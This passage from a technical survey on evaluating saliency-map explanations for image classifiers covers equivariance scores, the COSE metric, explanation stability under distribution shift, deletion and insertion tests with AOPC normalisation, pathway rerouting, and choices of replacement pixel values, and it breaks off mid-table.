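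### Invariance and equivariance

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) defines two scores for an explanation $E$ under a group $G$ of transformations. A group contains every combination of its members and the reverse of each one. For example, the four quarter turns of a picture, with and without mirroring, form a group of eight.

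$$\mathrm{Inv}(E,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big(E(gx),\,E(x)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(E,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big(E(gx),\,g\,E(x)\big)$$

The similarity $s$ is cosine similarity, so a perfect score is 1. Invariance suits explanations without positions, such as a list of the concepts the network found in the picture, because a photograph that contains a beak still contains one after a quarter turn. An explanation map has positions, so it should turn with the picture, and equivariance is the right standard. For changes that leave every pixel in place, such as lower contrast, the map should stay the same.

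The only difference between the formulas is that the second transforms the first map before comparing. Suppose a kingfisher's head is in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 picture, and the picture then makes a quarter turn clockwise. A perfectly equivariant method might give these two maps:

$$E(x)=\begin{pmatrix}9&3&0\\3&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad E(gx)=\begin{pmatrix}0&3&9\\0&0&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

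Turning the first map clockwise makes it identical to the second, so their cosine similarity is 1. Without this rotation, the cosine similarity is 0.09, the Pearson correlation is −0.22, and the strongest pixel in one map has a value of zero in the other. The method then looks very unstable, even though it marked the head both times.

Some studies turn the second map back instead. For quarter turns and mirroring, this gives the same score because these changes only rearrange pixels. Other angles place values between grid cells, so the software has to interpolate. If a map's only bright pixel lands halfway between two cells, linear interpolation gives half of its value to each. The cosine similarity with a map that has one bright pixel in either cell is then 0.71 at best. Interpolation therefore lowers the scores of maps with fine detail but hardly affects coarse ones. A 45-degree turn also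 pushes the corners, about 17 per cent of a square picture, out of the frame. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested only quarter turns and mirroring to avoid such artefacts, although the photograph classifiers they used were also designed for 45-degree turns.

### How the network affects equivariance

Some methods are equivariant by mathematical necessity, provided that the network's output doesn't change at all under the transformation. If $S(gx)=S(x)$ for every picture and $g$ only rearranges pixels, the chain rule gives

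$$\nabla S(gx)=g\,\nabla S(x)$$

so the plain gradient map moves exactly with the picture. Integrated Gradients has the same guarantee if its baseline looks the same after the transformation. Plain black does, but a fixed photograph of a river would not.

Gradient SHAP has no such guarantee because it draws its baselines at random. Crabbé and van der Schaar show five failures on small pictures of clothes. In each, shifting the picture left the network's output practically unchanged, but the cosine similarity of the aligned maps was between 0.06 and 0.21. Some of the difference between the maps may come from the random draws rather than the shift, and comparing two runs on the unshifted picture would show how much.

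The guarantees don't extend to networks that are only nearly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed one network through training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradient maps lost their equivariance. This can happen because a small change to the score function can change its gradient by a large amount. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000\,x_i)$ to a class score changes the score by at most 0.01, but it can change the gradient at pixel $i$ by 10.

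A network may also switch to different evidence for a flipped picture, even if the label stays the same. A faithful map should then fail the equivariance test. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, treated this as a fault in the network. Their explanation method adds regions of the picture one at a time until these regions alone give a high enough class score. They retrained the network so that this search would pick the mirrored regions in the same order on a flipped picture. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. They used this search instead of Grad-CAM because training for matching Grad-CAM maps might align the maps without aligning the evidence.

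High equivariance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. An edge detector is perfectly equivariant under quarter turns. So is a map that always shows a disc in the centre, although shifting the image sideways would reveal the problem because the disc would not move with the bird. One can even build in equivariance by computing maps for all eight rotated and mirrored versions of an image, undoing the transformation on each map and averaging the results. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved the corresponding result for invariant explanations, but prefer methods that are invariant by design.

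On heartbeat recordings, equivariance was negatively correlated with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation map under small noise. The correlation ranged from −0.23 to −0.62, depending on the explanation method. Less sensitive explanations tended to be more equivariant, but the relationship was too weak for one test to replace the other.

### The COSE metric

A constant map does well on any test that only rewards similarity. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, added the opposite requirement, that the map should change when the prediction does. They sorted pairs of maps into two groups. Set $K$ contains the pairs for which the network gave the same class, and set $F$ contains the pairs for which it gave different classes. With $a$ and $b$ for the two maps of a pair, after undoing any rotation, shift or flip,

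$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{K}\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b),\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{F}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2\cdot\text{consistency}\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

For each pair in $F$, either altering the picture changed the prediction, or an earlier training checkpoint of the network gave a different class for the same picture. Elangovan and Ting counted differences between training stages as instability, but only for pictures that the network labelled correctly at both stages, so the two approaches don't conflict.

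A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. Maps of pure noise also score close to 0, because their consistency is close to 0. If a method's maps have the same average SSIM, $s$, whether or not the prediction changed, its COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which is at most 50 per cent. A score above 50 per cent therefore requires maps that change more when the prediction changes than when it does not.

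The 2023 experiments covered seven explanation methods, five datasets and eight networks (four designs, each pretrained in two ways). The researchers trained the networks on the same kinds of alteration used in the test, so that the altered pictures would resemble their training data. CUB200 is a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Some of the scores are shown below, in per cent.

| Method | Overall | CUB200, ResNet-50 | CUB200, ViT-B/16 |
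|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.7 | 44.0 | 64.8 |
| BlurIG | 63.2 | 58.6 | 59.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.3 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| LIME | 60.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 57.9 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| Guided IG | 54.7 | 56.5 | 61.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.6 | 40.7 | 56.7 |

BlurIG and Guided IG are variants of Integrated Gradients that follow different paths from the baseline to the image. Grad-CAM ranked first in 65 per cent of the network-dataset combinations. Even so, a score of 64.7 per cent is not far above 50. A method would score about 65 per cent if its maps had an average SSIM of 0.65 when the prediction stayed the same and 0.35 when it changed.

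Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM struggles on CUB200 because it marks large areas, while bird species differ in small details. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM had the highest score of all seven methods on the same birds with the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also scored 60.6 with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose last feature maps are as coarse as ResNet-50's.

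Low sensitivity on birds may not be a fault. If the network classifies birds by breast colour, its prediction should change when the breast is orange in one picture and grey in the other, but a correct map marks the breast in both.

The size of the alteration is another confound. Strong blur is more likely than weak blur to change both the prediction and the map, so the pairs in $F$ probably contain stronger alterations than the pairs in $K$. Daroya and colleagues found that consistency fell and sensitivity rose as changes of colour, contrast or blur became stronger. A method could therefore score above 50 per cent because its maps change more under stronger blur, even if they don't track the prediction. Comparing changed and unchanged predictions at the same strength of blur would remove this advantage.

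### Paired and unpaired shift

A distribution shift is a change in the kind of pictures the network receives. In a paired shift, researchers have two versions of each picture, such as a clean and a foggy one, or photographs of the same skin lesion from two cameras. They can compare the explanation maps one to one, although photographs from two cameras need aligning first. In an unpaired shift, the new pictures show different objects, so researchers can only compare averages.

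Paired comparisons can show which explanations changed. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) corrupts pictures and tracks how concept scores change in networks that first score a set of concepts and then derive the class from those scores. Concept scores have no positions, so they should stay the same under corruption. In one network with 2,048 concepts, most scores moved by around 0.05, but the most fragile moved by up to 0.12, a difference that an average over all concepts would hide. Stronger corruption moved the scores further. Each concept in that network is a crop from a picture. The robust concepts were large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the fragile ones were thin, low-resolution slivers.

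With unpaired pictures, the average stability can change even if no individual explanation does. Suppose a method has a stability of 0.9 on moles and 0.6 on skin cancers, whichever camera took the picture. If 80 per cent of a clinic's pictures show moles and the rest show skin cancers, the average is 0.84. At a clinic where only 20 per cent show moles, it is 0.66.

In a small test, Crabbé and van der Schaar took networks trained on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, and measured equivariance on a similar set, CINIC-10. Each score compares a picture with its own rotated and mirrored versions, so only the comparison between the two sets is unpaired.

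| Method | Equivariance on CINIC-10 |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.85 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.81 |

The researchers found these scores consistent with the STL-10 results, but the shift was mild. STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet. The main differences are that CINIC-10 has smaller pictures, which they enlarged, and frogs instead of monkeys.

The 0.85 average similarity is also less reassuring than it looks. The paper's examples of visibly different maps, from DeepLIFT on STL-10, have similarities of 0.66 to 0.72, which is not very far below that average. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would score exactly 1 on an invariant network, so its shortfall of 0.13 is due to the network not being invariant.

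Larger shifts may degrade explanations more. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) pairs familiar datasets with unfamiliar ones and reports that existing subset-selection methods, which explain a prediction by a small set of regions, perform poorly on the unfamiliar datasets.

### A skin-lesion audit across devices

In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026), Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues trained a network to distinguish four skin conditions, mostly on pictures from dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments dermatologists use. They tested it on smartphone photographs. Macro-F1, an average over the four conditions that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 74.3 to 54.9 per cent.

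To test the explanations, they altered each picture in six ways:

- 15 per cent more brightness
- 15 per cent more contrast
- a gamma correction of 1.15, which changes mid-tones most
- Gaussian blur with a radius of 1
- JPEG compression at quality 70
- shrinking to half size and enlarging again

None of these moves the lesion, so the maps need no alignment. The score for one explanation method is the average rank correlation between the old map and the six new ones, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

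$$\mathrm{ESS}(x)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{\rho_s\big(E(x),E(x'_k)\big)+1}{2}$$

They computed it on 16 pictures from each of three sources. The third, DDI, is a collection of clinical photographs from Stanford. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Source | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sources, held-out pictures | 0.611 ± 0.380 | 0.891 ± 0.033 | 0.751 ± 0.183 |
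| Smartphone | 0.666 ± 0.240 | 0.821 ± 0.090 | 0.744 ± 0.143 |
| DDI | 0.540 ± 0.387 | 0.876 ± 0.061 | 0.708 ± 0.209 |

The combined stability score was almost the same on smartphone pictures, where the network was much less accurate, but it averages two methods whose scores moved in opposite directions. The score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.891 to 0.821, a drop of about three standard errors even with 16 pictures per source. The score for Grad-CAM++ rose by 0.055, well within its sampling error.

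Unrelated maps score about 0.5 on this scale. The 0.540 for Grad-CAM++ on DDI corresponds to a correlation of 0.08, so its maps before and after a mild alteration had little in common on average. The large standard deviations imply that some images scored well below 0.5, which means the alteration partly reversed the ranking of the pixels. One possible cause is a change in the network's prediction. The six alterations preserve the patient's true diagnosis, but the audit doesn't describe any check that the network's prediction stayed the same.

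The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the camera, because the mix of conditions differed. Moles made up about 70 per cent of the training sources but 18 per cent of the smartphone pictures, where basal cell carcinoma dominated. When Shakir and colleagues resampled the test pictures to give all four conditions equal weight, the gap in macro-F1 shrank from 19.4 to 14.8 percentage points. They did not repeat this for explanation stability, and 16 pictures per source would probably have been too few.

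Shakir and colleagues state that stability is not evidence that a diagnosis is correct, that the map lies on the lesion, or that the marked pixels caused the prediction. They had no verified lesion outlines, so they could not measure localisation. In one of their examples, the network called a melanoma a harmless mole with a confidence of 0.906. The explanations for that mistake had a stability of 0.899, higher than the 0.677 for a correctly diagnosed carcinoma from the same sources.

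### Perturbations that stay close to the data

Real photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, and they are very regular. For example, neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky have nearly the same colour. Researchers often describe realistic inputs as lying on or near a data manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all inputs. Independent pixel noise usually moves a picture off this surface, into a region where training did little to shape the network's behaviour. This may be why faint noise made Kiourti and colleagues' network misclassify so many copies of a picture.

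Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, stayed closer to the data by moving each test case towards a real one. They worked with tables, such as census and bank records:

1. Group the validation records into clusters of about ten, and pick the most central record of each, its medoid.
2. For a test record $x$, find its cluster and the nearest medoids of other clusters, usually five.
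3. Choose one of them, $x_M$, at random and move a small step towards it. The step $a$ varies at random, with a default average of 0.05:

$$\tilde x=(1-a)\,x+a\,x_M$$

4. Make at least 100 such neighbours, discard those that the network puts in another class, and average the rank correlation between their explanations and the original one.

For categorical features such as occupation, step 3 occasionally copies the medoid's value instead. The researchers tuned the settings so that at least 95 per cent of neighbours kept their class, and did the same for a comparison method that adds random noise.

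Explanations scored higher on the medoid-based neighbours than on the noisy ones. This is weak evidence that the new test is fairer, because Vascotto and colleagues had already listed higher scores near the data as a property of a good test. The two kinds of neighbour may also lie at different distances from the original record, and a shorter distance alone would raise the score.

A second, more informative experiment trained three networks per dataset and checked whether low stability predicted which records the networks would disagree about. With a combined explanation, which merges the feature rankings of three methods, the medoid-based test predicted disagreement better than the noise test on five of seven datasets. On the census data, the noise test did clearly better, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

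The recipe doesn't transfer directly to photographs. A record halfway between two bank customers is a plausible customer, but a pixel-by-pixel mixture of two photographs is a double exposure. Images need a generative model or natural variation, such as successive video frames. Kiourti and colleagues trained a separate generative network for each test picture $x$. It produces pictures $\tilde x$ that meet two conditions, with limits $\delta$ and $r$ set by the experimenter:

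$$|S_c(x)-S_c(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\qquad \|x-\tilde x\|_2\le r$$

The stability score is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of these neighbours. The first condition removes cases in which the network's response changed a lot, which pixel noise can't rule out. But the generator trains only on copies of one picture, so it doesn't learn how real photographs vary, and the neighbours it produces may still lie off the manifold.

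## Testing an explanation by deleting or inserting pixels

Deletion tests are meant to check whether a single map is right, which stability tests can't do because they only compare two maps with each other.

### The algorithm

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the version that has become standard:

1. Compute the map for the predicted class and rank the pixels from most to least important.
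2. Record the probability of that class for the untouched picture.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels in the ranking to zero.
4. Run the network again and record the probability of the same class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no pixels are left.
6. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means that the probability fell fast, which counts in the map's favour. The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the sharp pixels from the top of the ranking, so a large area is better.

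Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank* that both tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. On a three-pixel picture, the maps (10, 8, 3) and (100, 2, 1) therefore get identical scores.

Deletion grew out of pixel flipping, a test for binary pictures that switches one pixel after another to its opposite value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They filled regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, one region at a time, and stopped after the 100 highest-ranked regions, about 16 per cent of the picture. With $f(x^{(k)})$ for the class score after $k$ of $L$ regions, their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averaged over all pictures:

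$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

A larger AOPC is better because it measures the drop in the classifier's score. On three sets of 5,040 photographs, layer-wise relevance propagation scored best and plain gradients worst. Samek and colleagues reported every result relative to a random order, a useful control because the score eventually falls whatever the order. For one scene classifier, gradient maps at first beat the random order on pictures from the classifier's training collection, but did worse than random on scenes from another collection. So a faithfulness score can change with the source of the pictures, even when the network and the explanation method stay the same.

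Removing the least important regions first gives a second check. With a good map, the score should stay high until the last few regions are removed. Samek and colleagues subtracted the most-important-first curve from the least-important-first curve and used the area between them. If both tests use the same replacement colour, least-important-first deletion is the insertion test run backwards, because removing the bottom 30 per cent of the ranking leaves the same picture as inserting the top 70 per cent.

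### Maps that win one test and lose the other

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ran both tests on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network. These are some of their results:

| Method | VGG16 deletion (lower is better) | VGG16 insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.154 |
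| SmoothGrad | 0.075 | 0.339 | 0.117 | 0.395 |
| Plain gradient | 0.076 | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.257 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.453 | 0.139 | 0.563 |
| RISE | 0.103 | 0.431 | 0.125 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.119 | 0.477 | 0.142 | 0.553 |

The two tests rank these methods in almost opposite order. Integrated Gradients is the best of the six by deletion and the worst by insertion.

Sharpness probably explains much of this. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of its own explanation method and found that sharper maps did better on deletion, while coarser maps did better on insertion. Blacking out scattered pixels can quickly stop a network from recognizing a kingfisher, but revealing only those pixels on an empty canvas doesn't show enough of the bird for the network to recognize it. The paper favors deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion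 starts far from it.

The deletion and insertion tests can also disagree because they check different claims. Suppose the kingfisher probability is 0.5 if the head or the breast is visible, with no bonus for both, plus 0.4 if the water is visible. One explanation highlights the head and another highlights the water. Deleting the head from the full image leaves the probability at 0.9 because the breast is still visible, while deleting the water lowers it to 0.5, so the deletion test favors the water. Inserting only the head gives 0.5 and inserting only the water gives 0.4, so the insertion test favors the head.

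| Explanation | Probability with only this region | Probability without this region |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Water | 0.4 | 0.5 |

An explanation that names the head scores higher when the test keeps only the named region, and one that names the water scores higher when the test removes it. Researchers working on text models call the first criterion sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. They conclude that whoever picks a criterion has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. For instance, an engineer who wants to know whether the network would fail away from rivers needs the removal test.

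### The effect of the network's confidence

Deletion scores also depend on the network's initial confidence. Suppose a map ranks the four regions of a picture. The table shows the class probability for three networks as the regions disappear in that order.

| Network | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area | Area ÷ start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.333 |
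| All probabilities × ⅔ | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.333 |
| All logits halved | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.511 |

The first area is $0.25\times(0.65+0.30+0.15+0.10)=0.30$, from four strips that are each a quarter wide. The second network's area is 0.20, which looks better, although the ranking of the regions and the shape of the curve are the same. Dividing by the starting probability removes the difference. AOPC has the opposite bias, because a confident network's probability can drop further. It is 0.56 for the first network and 0.37 for the second, which makes the first look better.

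The results of Petsiuk and colleagues fit this pattern. All four explanation methods they compared scored lower on VGG16 than on ResNet-50 for both deletion, where lower is better, and insertion, where lower is worse. For RISE, deletion was 0.098 on VGG16 against 0.108 on ResNet-50, and insertion was 0.666 against 0.727, so both were 8 or 9 per cent lower. Only the insertion scores are better for ResNet-50, although Petsiuk and colleagues describe the values in general as better for it and attribute this to its being the better classifier. If VGG16 were slightly less confident than ResNet-50, both differences would appear even if the maps were equally good.

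Samek and colleagues found that AOPC followed a network's accuracy during training on CIFAR-10, and suggested that well-trained networks produce more meaningful maps. But networks usually also grow more confident as they train, which could raise AOPC by itself.

Dividing by the starting probability corrects the score only if the whole curve shrinks in proportion, which rarely happens with softmax. The third row of the table shows the first network with both logits halved, assuming it has just two classes. Halving them doesn't change the label on any picture, but it raises the corrected score from 0.333 to 0.511.

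Division also can't correct for how widely a network spreads its evidence. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models of four inputs:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Both models output exactly 1 when all inputs are 1, so dividing by the starting score changes nothing. The weights are the perfect explanation of each model. Yet when inputs are deleted in order of importance, the average drop is 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$, because $f_2$ relies mostly on a single input.

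Interactions between inputs matter even more. One of their models adds 0.7 if either of the first two inputs is present and 0.3 if either of the last two is. No order of removal can score above 0.6 on this model. Another model adds the same amounts only if both inputs in a pair are present, and no order can score below 0.65 on it. The worst possible explanation of the second model therefore scores higher than the best possible explanation of the first.

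Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order could reach for that model and input, and to rescale:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

In tests on twelve language models, the upper limit for short restaurant and business reviews averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first but poor for the second. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations but rarely changed how explanation methods ranked within one model. Raw scores are therefore reasonably safe for comparing methods on a single model.

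Even an approximate search for the limits, which keeps the five best orders at each step, needs about $5N^2$ runs of the network for $N$ inputs. That is about 192,000 runs for a photograph cut into 196 patches, and more than 12 billion for single pixels. The rescaling also doesn't correct for how the network responds to damaged pictures. If black squares of any kind disrupt its predictions, its curve falls steeply for every map.

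### Fidelity correlation and infidelity

Deletion looks at one sequence of removals and ignores the map's values. Fidelity correlation and infidelity check the values too. The fidelity correlation of Bhatt and colleagues, which they call faithfulness, compares each random set's total importance with the drop in the class score. All sets $R$ contain the same number of pixels $m$:

$$\mathrm{corr}_{|R|=m}\Big(\sum_{i\in R}E_i(x),\;\; S_c(x)-S_c(x_{R\to\bar x})\Big)$$

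Here $x_{R\to\bar x}$ is the picture with the pixels in $R$ replaced by their baseline values. Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, is instead the average squared error of the predicted drop, so lower values are better.

Suppose four regions independently contribute 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to a score, and the experimenter removes one region at a time.

| Map | Fidelity correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
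| (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| The same, doubled | 1 | 0.075 |
| The same, plus 10 everywhere | 1 | 100 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | undefined | 0.075 |

Correlation is unaffected by the scale of the map. It is also unaffected by a constant added to the map, because every set of pixels has the same size. Infidelity penalises both changes, so a map with every value double the correct one gets the same score as a map of zeros, even though it ranks the pixels correctly. Correlation is the more suitable test if people will only look at the heatmap's colours, and infidelity is more suitable if they will read the values as contributions.

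Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample of random sets of pixels may not give an accurate correlation. In a photograph, the sample covers only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. Changing 100 random pixels out of 50,176 also barely affects the class score, so with sets that small the correlation mostly reflects noise.

### The smallest deletion that changes the class

A simpler test counts how many pixels have to go before the network changes its label. Using the ranking from the map, the score is

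$$k^*=\min\{k:\ \text{the label of } x^{(k)} \text{ differs from the label of } x\}$$

In the four-region example with two classes, deleting one region lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40 and flips the label. Halving the logits doesn't affect this result because it never changes which class ranks first. The number of deletions needed to flip the label is therefore less sensitive to confidence than the area under the curve.

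The count still depends on the network. If the network only barely favored an image's label, removing almost any pixels flips it. Edin and colleagues suspect that networks that use few features get artificially good scores on this measure too. The count also discards the rest of the curve, so two maps that flip the label at the same step get the same score, even if one ranks the remaining pixels at random.

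The number of pixels the test deletes to change the class is an upper limit on the minimum needed, because the test deletes pixels only in the map's ranked order. Finding the true minimum would mean searching all sets of pixels. Fong and colleagues turned this search into an explanation method that looks for the smallest region with the largest influence on the output.

### Pathway rerouting

Some maps beat others on both deletion and insertion. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024), an adversarial analysis of such tests, gives the example of a rooster photograph for which a method called SHAPE had a deletion area 77 per cent smaller than Grad-CAM's and an insertion area almost 50 per cent larger. But both tests measure only the network's output, and the network can reach the original label for a partly restored picture through different internal features. Zhang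 and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

To provoke it, they built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), a method that optimises the insertion score directly. EQO searches for five soft masks that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the picture, each lying inside the next larger one. It optimises each mask for 100 steps to raise the logit of the original class, then averages the five masks to produce the explanation map. The map is then scored with the ordinary insertion test.

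They measured rerouting as follows:

1. Take the untouched picture and switch off channels (feature maps) in the network's last feature block one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the class probability most.
2. Stop when the probability has halved. The channels that are now off supported the original prediction.
3. Run the insertion test with the network intact, then again with those channels off.
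4. Divide the second insertion score by the first. The result is $\rho$.

A high $\rho$ means that the insertion score hardly depends on the features behind the original prediction.

| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 ρ | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| FG-VCE, the best existing method | 0.487 | 0.418 | 0.566 | 0.457 |
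| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, strict | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, relaxed | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

On VGG16, EQO still has an insertion score of about 0.58 with the supporting channels switched off, which is higher than any existing method scored with the network intact. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score.

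A high $\rho$ could also arise because EQO pushes the logit up. Once a logit is far above the others, the probability stays near 1 even if the network loses several useful channels, so those channels might still contribute as much as before. A second experiment avoids this ambiguity. Zhang and McMillan ran EQO on an entirely black picture, targeting each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network didn't already predict. The replacement colour differed from black, so the masks could draw patterns. VGG16 predicted the target class in 94.7 per cent of cases, and ResNet-50 in 97.1 per cent. The shape of a mask can therefore create evidence that the picture never contained.

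The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, acts while EQO searches for the masks. At each layer, it compares the current activations with those for the untouched picture. Wherever the next step would move an activation further from its original value, ClipGrad sets that entry of the gradient to zero. A relaxed version stops only units that were inactive on the untouched picture from becoming more active. Both versions brought $\rho$ back to the range of existing methods and cut the success rate on black pictures to 0.1 per cent. Their insertion scores remained higher than those of every existing method.

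No single check is enough to detect rerouting. Another ClipGrad variant had an unremarkable $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16 but produced the requested class from 95.2 per cent of black pictures. On a vision transformer, where the researchers masked image patches instead of channels, EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly lower than the 0.467 of AttnLRP, which doesn't optimise insertion. Zhang and McMillan recommend reporting a pathway check alongside insertion. EQO also had the worst deletion scores of all the methods on ImageNet, at 0.185 and 0.207, which would have been grounds for suspicion.

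These results don't show that Grad-CAM or RISE suffer from rerouting. The risk is greatest for methods trained to do well on the test. Schinagl and colleagues, for example, train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. They rank whole regions instead of single pixels during training, partly to discourage shortcuts. Measuring $\rho$ for such maps would show whether ranking regions is enough to prevent rerouting.

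### One mask for all photographs of a person

A deletion test normally uses the picture that produced the map. Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues (*Faces in Focus*, 2026) asked whether the marked pixels also matter in other photographs of the same person and for other networks. They were studying privacy, where a mask that protects only one photograph is of little use.

Face-recognition networks turn each face into a list of numbers and compare the lists, so the maps explain the similarity of two photographs instead of a class score. The researchers averaged the maps over all pairs of photographs of a person and selected the top 1 per cent of pixels. They covered those positions in every photograph of that person and measured how often the network still recognised the person. The benchmark has seven convolutional networks, three photograph collections and five ways of covering pixels: black,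 white, random values, the average value and blur. The table shows average recognition accuracy when the pixels are covered in black, so a lower value means the map found pixels that matter more for recognition.

| Method | General photographs (LFW) | Large age gaps (CALFW) | Varied poses (CPLFW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.622 | 0.485 | 0.375 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.851 | 0.748 | 0.661 |
| S-RISE | 0.945 | 0.853 | 0.797 |
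| CorrRISE | 0.954 | 0.859 | 0.817 |
| LayerCAM | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.812 |

With no mask applied, the seven networks averaged 0.967 on LFW. S-RISE and CorrRISE are versions of RISE for faces, and CorrRISE had earlier done well in insertion and deletion tests on single pairs of photographs. Its low impact here means a good deletion score on one pair is weak evidence about the person's other photographs.

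The comparison somewhat favours the gradient-based methods. The researchers chose the layer and loss function for those methods to maximise the drop in accuracy, but ran S-RISE and CorrRISE with the settings from their original papers. Tuning can't explain the whole lead, because Grad-CAM++ lowered accuracy to 0.77 even before tuning, compared with 0.92 for S-RISE.

Grad-CAM++ masks made from one network also worked on others. On CPLFW, masks from one FaceNet model lowered the accuracy of all seven networks to between 0.04 and 0.15. Two networks trained on synthetic faces had seemed resistant to masks made from their own maps, but the FaceNet masks lowered their accuracy to 0.04 and 0.08, so their own maps had apparently missed pixels those networks relied on.

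It is less clear that the masks work by hiding a person's identity. In an earlier round on LFW, Grad-CAM++ masks lowered accuracy to about 0.77 when filled with black, white, random or average-coloured pixels, but blurring the same pixels left it at 0.966. Blur may remove too little detail from such small areas, or the drop may come from the hard edges and odd colours that the other fills add. Borsukiewicz and colleagues left blur out of the final comparison because it had little effect. Including it would have changed the ranking, since S-RISE caused the largest drop under blur, to 0.939.

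## What replaces the deleted pixels

A digital image can't have empty pixels, so every deletion test must replace the deleted pixels with something. The choice of replacement can decide the result, as it did for the black and blurred face masks. If a black patch over a kingfisher's head lowers the kingfisher probability, the network may have lost evidence it relied on, but it may also be reacting to an out-of-distribution image. Only the loss of evidence supports the explanation map.

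*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that accuracy falls both because deleting pixels removes information and because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while another trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. So lost information accounts for about 13 percentage points of the fall, and unfamiliarity for most of the other 63. The split is rough, because the second network may have learned to use evidence that the first one ignored.

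### What each replacement value removes

| Replacement | What remains of the deleted area | What looks unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Black or mean colour | Its outline | Flat areas with hard edges |
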